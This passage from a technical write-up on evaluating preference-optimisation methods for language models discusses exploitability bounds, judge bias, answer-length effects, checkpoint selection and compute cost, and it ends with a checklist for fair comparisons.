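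Tiapkin and colleagues give 99.9% confidence intervals of ±1.7 points for the direct comparisons. Sampling error alone would produce intervals that wide with about 9,400 comparisons, so the intervals probably don't account for differences between training runs. The seed pairings in the summarisation study had standard deviations of 2 to 4 points even with 2,000 prompts in each, so most of that variation must come from training.

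### Measuring exploitability

A policy's exploitability is at least its strongest rival's win rate against it in a round robin, minus one half. In the summarisation sweep, this lower bound is 0.092 for self-play and 0.352 for the β = 1 model. For β = 0.125 it is zero, because no listed rival won more than 47% against it, but that policy could still be far from an equilibrium. In the Sunday game, a round robin between μ, a policy that always recommends the outdoors (A) and one that always recommends television (C) would also give the television policy a bound of zero. Its real exploitability is 0.20, because B beats it 70% of the time, but the round robin would miss this because no player gives B.

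Rivals trained from the same SFT model with similar methods are especially likely to leave such gaps because they tend to write similar answers. Calandriello and colleagues conclude from their round robin that online IPO and IPO-MD are closer to a Nash equilibrium than the other methods, but their data show only that neither model lost by a clear margin to any of five rivals.

In a small game, researchers can compute the best possible opponent exactly. Tiapkin and colleagues did this for neural networks trained on synthetic games with non-transitive preferences, averaging over 25 random seeds. Online DPO diverged. For online IPO and the other baselines, exploitability in the regularised game fluctuated during training instead of falling steadily. Yet in the 4-billion-parameter experiment, online DPO beat online IPO. The two tests may disagree because the synthetic games contain preference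 cycles by design, while the language-model judge's preferences may contain few. Results on small games therefore cannot replace measurements on the language model.

A direct test of a language model's exploitability would freeze the finished policy and train a new model to beat it, using the update for a fixed opponent. The new model's win rate is again only a lower bound on exploitability, since the training may go badly. In the summarisation sweep, the β = 1 model was trained specifically against the SFT policy and won 94.3% of its comparisons, while the RLHF model, which never trained against SFT answers as such, won 99.0%. Relying on the β = 1 model alone would therefore have underestimated the SFT policy's exploitability. A credible test needs several exploiters, trained with different methods and settings.

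Searching for a better answer to each prompt takes less compute than training. For every prompt, an evaluator can draw 16 candidate answers, compare each with ten answers from the frozen policy and keep the candidate with the most wins. The candidates should come from several models, because a policy that always gives A will never produce the C that beats it. The evaluator should then compare the kept candidate with fresh answers from the policy, because picking the best of 16 inflates its win rate. Even if every verdict were a coin flip, the best candidate would win about 78% of its ten comparisons, which gives an apparent exploitability of 0.28 when the true value is zero.

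### Baseline and judge

A baseline separates models best when they beat it clearly but not almost always. The RL baseline in the tuned summarisation study separated models well. Online IPO beat it 79.1% of the time, and online DPO beat it 72.7% of the time. From these rates, the odds rule predicts that online IPO would win 59% of direct comparisons with online DPO, and it won 60.8%.

Changing the judge can affect a result much more than changing the opponent does. Munos and colleagues also ran the whole round robin with the training judge, using 1,000 comparisons per pair.

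| Comparison | Training judge | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play against RLHF | 74.1% | 48.9% |
| β = 0.125 against RLHF | 76.9% | 59.8% |
| β = 0.125 against self-play | 54.7% | 59.2% |

Self-play scores far better than RLHF when judged by the preference model it was trained with, but the two perform about equally when judged by a larger model that neither was trained with. The training judge's figures nominally include the KL penalty, but the penalty explains little of self-play's lead. The RLHF model still scores 97.5% against the SFT model with the penalty included, and a win rate can't exceed 100%, so its penalty is at most about 2.5 points. Most of the remaining lead arises because self-play was optimized for this preference model, while RLHF was optimized for a separate reward model.

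The preference between β = 0.125 and self-play depends much less on the judge, because both policies were trained on the same preference model. Comparing opponents is therefore safer than comparing training pipelines, though an opponent that pushes the policy toward errors the judge misses could still benefit from a shared judge. A second judge does not remove biases it shares with the first. For example, language-model judges often favour longer answers, and both judges may do so.

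### Answer length

Tang and colleagues report AlpacaEval results with and without length correction. All the models in the table start from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Snorkel trained its model with iterated DPO, using the same PairRM judge as SPPO.

| Model | Corrected win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.11 | 14.72 | 1,676 |
| Iterated DPO, round 1 | 23.81 | 20.44 | 1,723 |
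| Iterated DPO, round 2 | 24.23 | 24.46 | 2,028 |
| Snorkel's model | 26.39 | 30.22 | 2,736 |
| SPPO, round 2 | 26.89 | 27.62 | 2,019 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.53 | 31.02 | 2,163 |
| RSPO, round 3 | 35.44 | 38.31 | 2,286 |

In its second round, iterated DPO's answers grew 18% longer and its raw win rate rose by four points, but the gain was only 0.4 points after correcting for length. This correction can also reverse a ranking. Snorkel's model leads the second-round SPPO model by 2.6 points before correction and trails it by half a point afterwards.

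RSPO's lead over SPPO in the third round falls only from 7.3 points to 6.9 after the length correction, so length does not explain it. The choice of penalty deserves more caution. Tang and colleagues found that a stronger reverse KL penalty made answers longer, while a stronger forward KL penalty made them shorter but lowered the win rate. They combined the two to do well on the corrected score, which is also the main score they report.

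### Choosing the checkpoint

Reporting the best of many checkpoints inflates the score, because the winner is partly the luckiest. In the tuned summarisation study, IPO-MD and Nash-MD-PG each had at least 150 candidates (15 checkpoints for each combination of five penalties and two reference shares). Even if all 150 were equally good, sampling noise from using 2,000 prompts would make the best one appear two and a half to three points better than it was. Calandriello and colleagues avoided this by retraining with the chosen settings and testing on new prompts.

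Zhou and colleagues reported the checkpoints they had selected. For their version of Nash-MD, these came from the eighth and tenth of ten epochs, so the run may still have been improving when it stopped. Their own method's best checkpoints came at the fifth and eighth epochs. Longer training could have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

Tang and colleagues compared the best of SPPO's nine rounds with the third round of their own method, which favoured the baseline. However, they tuned the penalty on the benchmark they report, so their method also involved a form of selection.

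Selecting a policy by its win rate against the reference μ can also yield a more exploitable one. In the self-play lap of the Sunday game, that win rate peaks at about 0.549 at the fifth step, where the policy's exploitability is 0.10, compared with 0.07 one step earlier and 0.06 for the untrained reference. With a mixture or a penalty, the circling dies down and the problem shrinks, so this selection method harms self-play most.

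### Generation cost

Methods trained for the same number of steps can require different amounts of computation. To generate answers, online IPO needs two model passes per token position, one for each answer. Sampling from the mixture takes two models, so Nash-MD-PG needs three passes and IPO-MD four. On these counts alone, the mixture methods need 50% to 100% more computation for generation than online IPO, and online IPO ties with IPO-MD while using half as much.

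The practical difference can be much larger. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD and EGPO out of their 4-billion-parameter experiment because they estimated that each configuration would take about 1,000 GPU-hours with the existing code. They attribute this to sampling from the mixture in Nash-MD and to repeatedly unloading and reloading the optimiser's state in EGPO. Twice as many passes would not make a method that slow, so the code probably can't use the fast generation software that a single model can. As a result, the largest of these experiments leaves out the most direct rivals to self-play, and the winning method beat only methods that use the same opponent.

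Methods also differ in how many answers they sample and how many judge calls they make per prompt. SPPO and RSPO sample five answers, INPO samples eight, and online IPO samples two. A method that wins when all methods get the same number of prompts may lose when they get the same number of GPU-hours or judge calls. If human raters replaced the model judge, their judgments would make up most of the cost.

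### A checklist for comparing opponents

- Change only the opponent. Keep the starting model, anchor, loss and training judge the same, and tune the learning rate and penalty separately for each opponent.
- Match the finished models directly against each other. Treat win rates above about 95% against the starting model as saturated.
- Use a judge that took no part in training, and report the training judge's verdicts beside its own.
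- Report average answer length with every win rate, and a length-corrected score where the benchmark offers one.
- Select checkpoints on one set of prompts and report results on another, after retraining with at least three seeds.
- Give the strongest rival's win rate against each model as a lower bound on exploitability. Include rivals that someone trained or searched for specifically to beat the final policy, and score them on fresh answers.
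- State the GPU-hours, sampled answers and judge calls for each method, and name any method left out because of cost.
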